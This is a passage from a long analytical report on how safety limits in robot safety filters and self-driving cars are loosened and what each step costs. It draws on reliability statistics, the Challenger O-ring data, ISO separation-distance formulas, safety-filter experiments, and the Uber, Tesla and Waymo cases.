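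Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit this danger. The assessor states only the part of her belief that she can defend, and the method assumes the worst about the rest. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to robots whose records contain no catastrophic failures. In one example, an assessor is 90 percent confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from a particular unsafe state is below 0.1 percent.

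If she believes the same about a filter's failures on demand, how confident should she be that the filter fails on no more than 1 percent of demands? The worst case consistent with her belief is a 90 percent chance that the true figure is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is just over 1 percent. After n catches and no failures, her confidence should be

(0.9 × 0.999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

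Five catches raise her confidence in the filter from 90 percent to 90.4 percent, and 300 raise it to 99.3 percent. As with the rule of three, the first few catches add little, but here she can take into account what she already knew about the filter.

After a failure, engineers usually fix the fault and restart the count of successes from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a result by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is stricter to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. If every failure probability seems equally likely at the start, a filter needs 98 straight successes to reach a 99 percent chance of handling the next demand. If it fails on its 50th demand, it needs 148 more successes when the record is kept, but only 98 when the count restarts. Discarding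 a failure because someone has explained it therefore makes the standard easier to meet.

Passing more tests does not always justify more confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a sceptic who doubts that the tests are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the sceptic's conservative confidence rises to a maximum and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long run of successes may mean that the tests are so similar that they succeed or fail together. For example, a robot that passes the same shelf 100,000 times has not been tested in 100,000 different situations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the fall does not occur if the system might be completely free of faults. That could be true of a very simple reactor protection system,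 but probably not of a filter that has to recognize people through a camera.

These methods can also account for changed conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers self-driving cars whose surroundings change, such as when summer is followed by months of rain, darkness and wet roads. It combines the earlier record with evidence gathered after the change, so a company needs less new evidence than if it started from nothing. But someone still has to judge how relevant the old record is, and they can't determine that from the old record alone.

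### O-rings at 31°F

The decision to launch Challenger is the best-known case of using a safety record to judge conditions it didn't cover. Engineers had examined the booster joints from 23 earlier flights, launched at temperatures between 53°F and 81°F. The temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far below that range.

*The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) reproduces the O-ring data from 23 earlier shuttle flights. Seven had damage to at least one O-ring in a field joint, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and those seven alone show no clear pattern. The other 16 all took off at 66°F or warmer. Across all 23, damage occurred on all four flights below 66°F and on three of the 19 at or above it. Much of the evidence about temperature therefore came from the uneventful flights, which the managers had left out of their comparison the night before the Challenger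 launch.

Simonoff fits a logistic regression, a curve in which each extra degree multiplies the odds of damage by the same factor. With all 23 flights, the odds fall by about 11 percent per degree. Extending the curve to 31°F gives each ring about an 82 percent chance of damage. Simonoff prefers to leave out one unusual flight, a launch at 75°F with two damaged rings, which raises the chance to 96 percent. He notes that this is an extrapolation.

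A damaged ring does not necessarily destroy a shuttle, since several shuttles had returned with damaged rings. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with at least 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

None of these exact figures deserves much trust. The data cover a range of 28 degrees, and the forecast was for 22 degrees below the lowest temperature in that range. The 23 flights can't show whether the curve keeps its shape that far down. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, consider logistic regression inherently deficient for forecasts outside the sampled range. Their model adds expert judgment about how strongly temperature affects the rings and gives a different probability for each assumed strength.

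The data were still good enough for the decision NASA faced. Damage had been more common on colder flights, engineers had a physical reason to expect this, and no flight had tested the joint anywhere near 31°F. Whether the risk was 5 percent or 20 percent, 24 safe returns did not justify launching that morning.

### Measuring how close the robots came

No shuttle was lost before Challenger, but engineers could measure erosion on the recovered boosters after almost every flight. Feynman argued that unless the risk of failure is extremely small, problems and near failures will appear within a reasonable number of trials, and ordinary statistics can be used to estimate the risk from them. He made a rough estimate this way for the shuttle's main engines, although none had ever destroyed a shuttle. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those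 failures in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which gave a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine for a 500-second mission.

For a robot arm, the equivalent measurement is the distance between the arm and the nearest person when the arm stops. Suppose that in the imaginary fleet, stops become ten times rarer with every five centimetres closer to the person, and that the loosened limit moves every stop five centimetres closer.

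| Distance left when the arm stops | Average number in 30 days, original limit | Average number in 30 days, loosened limit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 cm | 30 | 300 |
| Under 10 cm | 3 | 30 |
| Under 5 cm | 0.3 | 3 |
| Contact | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The last row matches the injury rates in the engineer's trial, where a clean month left her almost as uncertain as before. With the measure in the first row, she would see the problem within two days, because there would be about 20 stops under 15 centimetres instead of two. She wouldn't have to wait for an injury or decide which stops were real catches.

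Estimating the number of injuries from these distances is much less reliable than comparing the two columns. With the original limit, she would draw a line through 30 stops under 15 centimetres and three under 10, and extend it to contact. If she had happened to record six stops under 10 centimetres instead of three, the same method would predict eight times as many contacts. More data would make the line more precise, but could not prove that it stays straight over the last few centimetres. People who see an arm coming may step back at the last moment, which would make contact rarer than the line predicts, but others may be looking the other way and not move.

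The method also assumes that injuries are more extreme versions of near approaches. This is reasonable for braking distance, which varies smoothly with speed and load. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software often fails differently, from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. A cold O-ring could similarly fail by not moving into place in time, however little it had eroded, so measurements of erosion could not show how close that failure was. Likewise, if a robot's cameras fail to detect a person, the filter has no distance to record, and the log may show a clear aisle until contact.

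## Which limits in a robot's safety filter can be loosened, and what does each step cost?

The engineer in the earlier examples loosened only the distance at which an arm begins to brake. A real safety filter has many more settings, and changing some of them reduces the margin even if that distance stays the same. How much margin a change removes depends on how the filter works out which commands to allow.

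### How a barrier sets the approach speed

Researchers who put a filter under a learned planner often use a control barrier function, a method explained by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive while the robot is inside its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the robot in that set, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

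dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive multiplier that the designer also chooses. The robot may approach its limit, so h may fall, but never faster than α times its current value. The permitted rate shrinks as h shrinks and reaches zero at the limit. Some earlier methods did not let h fall at all, which was stricter than safety required.

Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter passes on the one closest to the planner's.

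Suppose an arm moves in a straight line towards a technician who is standing still, and its minimum distance is 50 centimetres. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5. When the arm approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α set at 2 per second, the arm can approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, 0.5 at 75 centimetres and 0.1 at 55 centimetres. If the planner commands 0.8 metres per second at 75 centimetres, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5.

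An engineer who wants the arm to work faster can loosen either the minimum distance or the multiplier α. Reducing the minimum distance to 40 centimetres raises the permitted speed at 75 centimetres from 0.5 to 0.7 metres per second. Doubling α instead raises it to 1.0. The larger multiplier doesn't seem to reduce safety, because in the equation the arm still comes to rest 50 centimetres from the technician.

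However, the equation assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A real arm might take 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to brake from 1 metre per second, covering 30 centimetres. With α at 2, the filter starts slowing the arm 50 centimetres before the limit, which is enough room, but with α at 4 it starts only 25 centimetres before, so the arm overruns by 5 centimetres. The technician is unhurt and may not notice. Ames and colleagues point out that noise and modelling errors can push a robot out of its safe set anyway, and that the same condition then drives it back. A brief overrun in the log might therefore look like ordinary noise.

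The filter limits how fast the gap between the technician and the arm can close, so her speed counts too if she walks towards the arm. At 1.6 metres per second, she closes the gap faster than the original filter allows at a distance of 1 metre, and the arm has to retreat. The rule that factories use for robots working near people already accounts for the possibility that somebody is walking towards the robot.

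### The distance needed to stop in time

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the formula for the required distance in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) has since moved most of that document into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot cells. Separation distance is in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with that annex. These rules were written for industry, and the companion standard for robot makers excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that deal with the public, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

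The required distance S is the sum of six terms. If the person walks at a steady speed and the robot brakes evenly,

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + ½v_r t_s + C + Z_h + Z_r

The person walks at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time t_r and braking time t_s. The robot travels at full speed v_r during the reaction time and averages half that speed while braking. C is an intrusion allowance for a body part, such as an outstretched hand, that gets past the sensor before being detected. Z_h and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

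For example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot approaching at 1.0. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 to brake. The person covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 while braking. The physical minimum distance is therefore 1.1 metres. Adding 0.2 metres for intrusion and a total of 0.1 for measurement errors brings the required distance to 1.4 metres.

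Now suppose the robot stops too often, and over a year or two engineers make three changes.

| Change | Required distance | Gap left for someone walking at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 1.40 m | 0.30 m |
| Assume people walk at 1.2 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.10 m |
| Halve the intrusion allowance | 1.10 m | None |
| Halve the allowance for measurement errors | 1.05 m | Contact before the robot stops |

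The final distance is less than the physical minimum for the original walking speed, although no single change removed more than 20 centimetres. Someone would have had an argument for each change. Most people at the site may well walk at 1.2 metres per second, few reach towards a moving robot, and the scanner may usually be more accurate than its data sheet specifies. The robot still stops with 15 centimetres to spare for someone who walks at 1.2 metres per second with her arms at her sides, so years could pass without an incident.

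At 1.6 metres per second, the same woman would meet the robot just before it stopped, when it was moving at less than 0.1 metres per second, and might only be startled. But the allowances exist for the rare occasion when several things go wrong at once. If her hand were 20 centimetres ahead of her and the measurements were wrong by the full 10 centimetres, the robot would still be moving at almost half its normal speed when it hit her hand.

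Changing the assumed walking speed would be the clearest departure from the rules. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that ISO 13855 fixes the speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. The intrusion allowance leaves more room for judgment, partly because it can serve several purposes. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes separation monitoring as a barrier function and predicts the person's movement assuming constant acceleration. Real people move less smoothly, and the intrusion allowance covers the resulting error. An engineer who cuts that allowance because nobody reaches into the cell would also cut the protection against somebody who suddenly speeds up.

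### A smaller zone in a working factory

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) describe how a company might make such a change with proper evidence. They put cameras in two working robot cells, recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts, and replayed those movements against different sizes of protective zone, the area in which a person's presence stops the robot. For one cell, their method recommended reducing the safety distance by about 17 percent, from 1.744 metres to 1.435. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells.

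The method keeps the standard's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and works out how fast the robot may move for each size of zone. A smaller zone causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. In the worked example, slowing the robot from 1.0 to 0.7 metres per second would reduce the required distance from 1.40 metres to about 1.08 with every allowance intact. That is almost as short as the 1.05 metres the engineers reached by cutting the allowances.

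Bajrami and colleagues found from occupancy records that people rarely entered large parts of the zone. These records show how often a zone of a given size would stop the robot, but not that the robot needs less room to stop when somebody does enter. A company that shrank the zone because those parts were usually empty, without also recalculating the speed, would be reducing its safety margin.

Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only two companies, and both were reluctant to change an approved safety design because any change meant a new risk assessment. This is limited evidence that safety margins do not shrink easily, at least where a change requires paperwork. There is also pressure to reduce them. In a survey of German firms that install robots, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75 percent said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

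### Settings that leave the distance unchanged

Some changes reduce the margin without altering any number that looks like a limit. For example, an engineer might set a filter to ignore a detection until it has lasted several camera frames, so that a reflection on a shiny floor does not stop the robot. At 30 frames a second, waiting for three more frames adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time. In the worked example, the person and the robot move another 26 centimetres closer together in that time. The stopping distance in the settings would still be 1.4 metres, but only 4 of the 30 centimetres of allowances would remain.

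A longer braking time has a similar effect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time varies with its balance controller and with where in its stride the stop begins. If a software update to the controller lengthened the stop in the worked example from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the required distance would rise from 1.4 to 1.82 metres. Keeping the distance at 1.4 metres would be loosening if somebody had measured the new stopping time, and drift otherwise.

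Force limits matter where contact is part of the job. A robot that hands over tools or works beside people can't always stay a metre away, so safety may depend on keeping any contact gentle. ISO's figures for contact limits are in an informative annex, which is guidance, although the main text has its own requirements for such robots. The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so an arm moving 10 percent faster carries 21 percent more energy.

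Other settings determine where and when a filter applies. An engineer may mask a corner of the room where a curtain keeps triggering the sensor, and the filter will then also ignore a person in that corner. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on muting a protective sensor (suspending it automatically for part of a cycle) and on overriding one.

Exemptions for particular tasks are hard to avoid, since a robot that must keep away from every object can't pick anything up. *ProbeAct* (2026), a system that helps a robot recover from failed attempts, uses a filter based on a barrier function to keep the gripper away from places where it has repeatedly failed. By design, the system bypasses this filter while the robot grasps and carries an object. It also doesn't add a permanent zone after every small error, because too many zones would reduce the robot's success rate. The exemption is reasonable because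 this filter isn't there to protect people. If a filter that did protect people had the same exemption, their safety would depend on the software correctly recognizing when a grasp had begun and ended.

Learned filters may have no limit expressed in centimetres or newtons. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a neural network to score each proposed action against a safety rule written in ordinary language. The filter allows an action only if its score reaches a threshold, set above zero to allow for errors in the network's learning. Lowering the threshold would loosen the filter, but an engineer could not tell from the number alone how much closer the robot could come to a person. The filter in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) blends a learned correction into the planner's commands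 with a weight of 0.5, which its designers chose after trying a range of weights in simulation.

Engineers can also loosen a learned filter by retraining it. Suppose a company collects a year of interventions, labels those that seem needless, and trains the filter not to repeat them. Necessary and needless interventions leave much the same record, so the company would label some necessary ones as needless. The filter would then learn to allow those unsafe motions, even though its threshold had not changed.

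Retraining a learned safety filter can be safer than leaving it unchanged. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports on a robot that moves soft objects. Without a filter, 57.8 percent of its runs in one task were safe. A filter trained in advance and left unchanged lowered that to 18.2 percent, while one that kept adapting to the planner raised it to 80.2 percent. A company could have good reason to update a learned filter often, but each update could move its limits in ways nobody chose.

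ISO's standard distinguishes the robot's maker, the integrator that builds it into a working cell, and the user that runs it, but allows one company to fill several of these roles. Contracts and products differ, so the table shows only who would probably control each setting.

| Setting | Who is likely to change it | What trace the change leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed, intrusion and error allowances | Integrator | A new distance calculation in the safety file |
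| Minimum distance or barrier multiplier | Maker or integrator | A changed value in the filter's settings |
| Force or speed limit | Integrator or site, within the maker's range | A changed value, and new contact measurements if anyone takes them |
| Delay before a detection counts | Maker or integrator | A changed sensor setting, with the same stopping distance |
| Ignored zone | Integrator or site | An edited map of the work area |
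| Exemption for a task | Whoever writes the task program | A line in that program, possibly outside the safety settings |
| Threshold or training of a learned filter | Maker, perhaps for the whole fleet at once | A new number or model file, with no distance to compare |

A reviewer who compared only stopping distances would miss most of these changes.

### What stricter filters cost in experiments

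Managers are likely to loosen a filter because they expect the robot to get more done. Recent experiments suggest that they are often wrong, and that how much work is lost depends heavily on what the filter does after it rejects a command.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, tested this most directly. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, to control a simulated arm carrying objects past a charged battery. A metal object close to both terminals could cause a short circuit, so they counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both. Without a filter, this happened in 26.9 percent of attempts, and the robot completed its task in 44.8 percent.

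One of the filters kept the object at least a set distance from each terminal and moved it away when the planner tried to bring it closer. With a distance of 10 millimetres, hazards fell to 1.6 percent of attempts and the robot completed 44.3 percent of its tasks. At 5 millimetres, hazards occurred in 8 percent of attempts, five times as often. The work lost at 10 millimetres could hardly have justified that increase, since the robot was already completing nearly as many tasks as it did with no filter.

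They then kept the rule and its margin fixed and changed only the response. The figures below are for a filter that intervened when the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals.

| Response to a rejected command | Tasks completed | Attempts with a hazard | Control steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | None |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Move away | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
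| Make the smallest correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |

Holding still hurt the robot's work the most and was no safer than moving away. It also produced ten times as many interventions, probably because a robot that stops at the edge of a forbidden region is still there when the planner repeats its command. A manager who saw the filter intervening on a fifth of all control steps might conclude that its margin was too large, when the problem was that it responded by holding the robot still.

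Making the smallest correction, as a control barrier function does, kept the robot working but left many more hazards. Cao and colleagues attribute this to small corrections keeping the object close to the edge, where repeated movement adds to the risk. Their barrier has its own multiplier, which sets how much of the remaining room a corrected command may use. When they raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, with a rule that combined the other two, hazards rose from 10.9 to 17.7 percent of attempts.

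These tests ran in a simulator that gave the filter exact positions, and they counted closeness as a hazard, rather than an actual short circuit. The margins did not carry over well to new objects. When Cao and colleagues reused the 10-millimetre setting with a different model carrying a bowl, it reduced hazards only from 9.4 to 6.2 percent. A setting can therefore become too loose when the robot picks up something new, even if nobody changes the setting.

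In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a barrier filter with another vision-language-action model, π0.5, in simulations where the arm was supposed to avoid certain objects, some of them moving. The filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps and reduced collisions, defined as shifting a hazard by more than a millimetre, from 65.6 to 27.3 percent of attempts. Task success barely changed, from 62.9 to 61.4 percent. A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

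The filter also changed how the robot failed, which the overall success rate doesn't show. In the tests with stationary objects, the share of attempts that avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.5 percent without a filter to 21.9 percent with one. Many more attempts succeeded without a collision, but a site that recorded unfinished tasks and not bumped objects would see mainly the increase in unfinished tasks. *VLPSA* (2026) found a similar pattern in one group of tasks: its filter reduced the number completed but nearly doubled the number completed safely.

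A safety filter can even help a robot complete more of its tasks. In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a barrier filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 percent, and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. Task success rose partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object it was looking for. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. The filter also pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the planner's training data, from which the arm sometimes couldn't recover.

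*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) addresses that problem with a filter that keeps the robot on the planner's intended path. In simulation, task success was 51 percent higher with this filter than with a barrier filter. On real robots, success averaged about 80 percent with or without the path-keeping filter. This suggests that redesigning how a strict filter responds could recover some of the work lost to it, without loosening the limit.

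These experiments placed hazards where the robot was likely to meet them, so they don't measure how often a filter prevents an injury in ordinary use. Such cases may be very rare in a working fleet. The results are better evidence of what a change in the settings does when a hazard is present than of how many people it would hurt.

### How to reduce interventions without using up margin

Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that safety systems assume a worst case that rarely exists, and so constantly restrict safe, productive work. He wants robots to slow down, reroute or pause as the situation requires instead of defaulting to an emergency stop. He adds that cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever triggered the stop. Cao and colleagues' results support his case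 for a better response, but the rarity of the worst case does not by itself justify moving a limit.

A better planner can reduce interventions without any change to the limits, because it proposes fewer commands that the filter has to reject. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trained each planner with the same filter it would have in deployment. The filter overrode the planners during training, and they learned strategies that avoided unnecessary overrides. None of the six terms in the separation formula depends on how good the planner is, so a better planner does not shorten the distance the robot needs to stop.

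A better sensor can justify a shorter distance, because two of those terms allow for measurement errors and a third for what the sensor misses. A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a machine when something breaks one of them. Its intrusion allowance in millimetres is 8(d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects needs an allowance of 128 millimetres, and one that detects 14-millimetre objects needs none. Replacing the coarser curtain with the finer one lets the engineer shorten the distance by 128 millimetres without reducing protection, because a hand can't reach as far before the curtain detects it.

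In the worked example, the engineer could shorten the distance by 5 centimetres if a new scanner reduced the total measurement error from 10 centimetres to 5 in tests that covered the dust, glare and dark clothing found at the site. She could not also halve the intrusion allowance unless the scanner detected hands sooner. If a colleague pointed out a year later how accurate the scanner had been, she could not subtract the same 5 centimetres again.

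Better information can improve both safety and output. Agarwal kept the same hazard detection method but replaced the filter's estimate of the hazard's movement with the true movement. Collisions fell from 22.4 to 20.2 percent of attempts, and task success rose from 64.7 to 68.6 percent. No real robot has perfect information about movement, but the result shows that some of the work lost to a filter is lost because of errors in its estimates of movement. An engineer who loosened the limit instead would recover some of that work but make the errors more dangerous.

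Counting interventions is not enough to tell which of these things has happened. Cao and colleagues gave their filter a persistent error, typically about 10 millimetres, in the size of the object the robot was carrying. When the filter underestimated the object, every clearance looked larger than it was. Interventions fell from 1.7 to 1.5 percent of control steps, which would have looked like a slight improvement on a chart of daily stops, but hazards rose from 1.6 to 12 percent of attempts.

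## Have makers of self-driving cars and robots loosened limits step by step?

Experiments with robot filters can't show whether companies loosen their settings in practice, or why. The closest working fleets with a public record are self-driving cars, which, like filtered robots, follow a planner within limits on how fast, how close and how hard they may move. They leave more public evidence than warehouse robots because they drive past other people's cameras and their makers have to file a recall if the software turns out to be unsafe.

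To match Vaughan's account, a case would need an earlier, stricter limit, someone with the authority to relax it, and a period without incident that people then used as a reason to relax it further. The best-documented fatal crash of a self-driving car has only some of these elements.

### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one employee behind the wheel. The NTSB's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

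The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and at each switch it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It determined only 1.2 seconds before impact that she was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her.

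Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

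If the car could still avoid a collision after that second, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation suggests that the limit on how quickly braking could build up, as well as the delay, made the impact more severe. If the car had begun braking as soon as it recognized the emergency, about 22 metres from Herzberg, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Its braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With that change and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

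Volvo had sold the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, and the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in defending its product. But closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British organization, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

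Until the autumn of 2017, two Uber employees rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made logging easier, and it gave both jobs to one person. The company described this as an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). Uber's operator in Tempe had a television show streaming on her phone, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. A camera faced her throughout, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

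Uber stopped testing the next day and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. Uber first shortened the one-second delay and tested the effect, then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, at least at 25 mph.

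The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture, but it did not describe a gradual loosening of limits. It presents the delay, the cap on braking and the disabled Volvo system as features of the design, and it does not mention any earlier, stricter values that Uber had abandoned. Only the staffing change clearly departed from one of Uber's own standards. The NTSB also does not report that Uber defended any of these choices by citing a good record. Uber could have tried to, since its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and another vehicle had struck Uber's in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents over the previous 18 months.

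The Tempe crash looks more like Rasmussen's account of the capsized ferry than like NASA's O-rings, because each choice depended on protection that another choice had weakened. The delay might have been tolerable with an attentive operator, and having only one operator might have been tolerable if the car had braked reliably for pedestrians.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Traffic law in the United States requires drivers to come to a complete halt at a stop sign, though many don't. Tesla loosened this limit in October 2020, when it began giving customers a test version of its driving software that could roll through some junctions with stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's 2022 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, the car could do this only if the driver had switched the feature on, every road at the junction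 had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. The regulator had tightened a limit after about 15 months, although Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

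The conditions made a rolling stop reasonable as long as the car detected everyone at the junction. A full stop also protects pedestrians the cameras miss, and 15 months without an injury to such a pedestrian is weak evidence that none will occur. But this was not normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense, because Tesla appears to have chosen 5.6 mph in a single design decision. The recall report does not describe a lower limit that Tesla raised after a period without incidents.

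### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market for driverless taxis. Its cars were known for being slow and excessively polite. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that this had changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told her that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would now cross a double yellow line to get round it.

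A regular passenger told Bindley that the cars would pass other cars more closely than a human driver. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. The cars also reportedly made rolling stops, although Waymo says it designs them to stop fully.

Some of this assertiveness may not reduce the safety margin. A car that takes its turn promptly at a four-way stop, for example, is easier for other drivers to predict than one that hesitates. But passing closer to a parked car does reduce the margin, and crossing into the opposite lane exposes the car to oncoming traffic. Waymo has not published the distances its cars keep or the dates on which it changed them, so outsiders can't tell how much margin it gave up or in how many steps. Ludwick said Waymo made the cars more assertive because the service had to work in busy streets. A spokeswoman also cited 100 million driverless miles and a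 low rate of serious crashes, but Bindley does not report that Waymo used this record to decide how assertive the cars should be.

### Passing stopped school buses

In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called it an "edge case". NHTSA opened an investigation in October, reasoning that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

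Using cameras on its buses, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), was that cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus would set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

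Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

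Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

The evidence doesn't establish that the push for assertive driving caused the school bus violations, although the timing suggests a link. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software beginning with a release on 20 August 2025. This suggests that something in that release contributed, but the change may not have been part of the assertive style. Bindley's article does not mention school buses, and the NTSB's preliminary findings do not mention assertiveness. In the January case, the car was cautious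 enough to stop and send a query.

There is also no sign that Waymo decided its cars could wait less carefully behind buses. Its clearest decision about risk was to keep operating while the problem remained. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children board and leave buses, and the district said Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision and said Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

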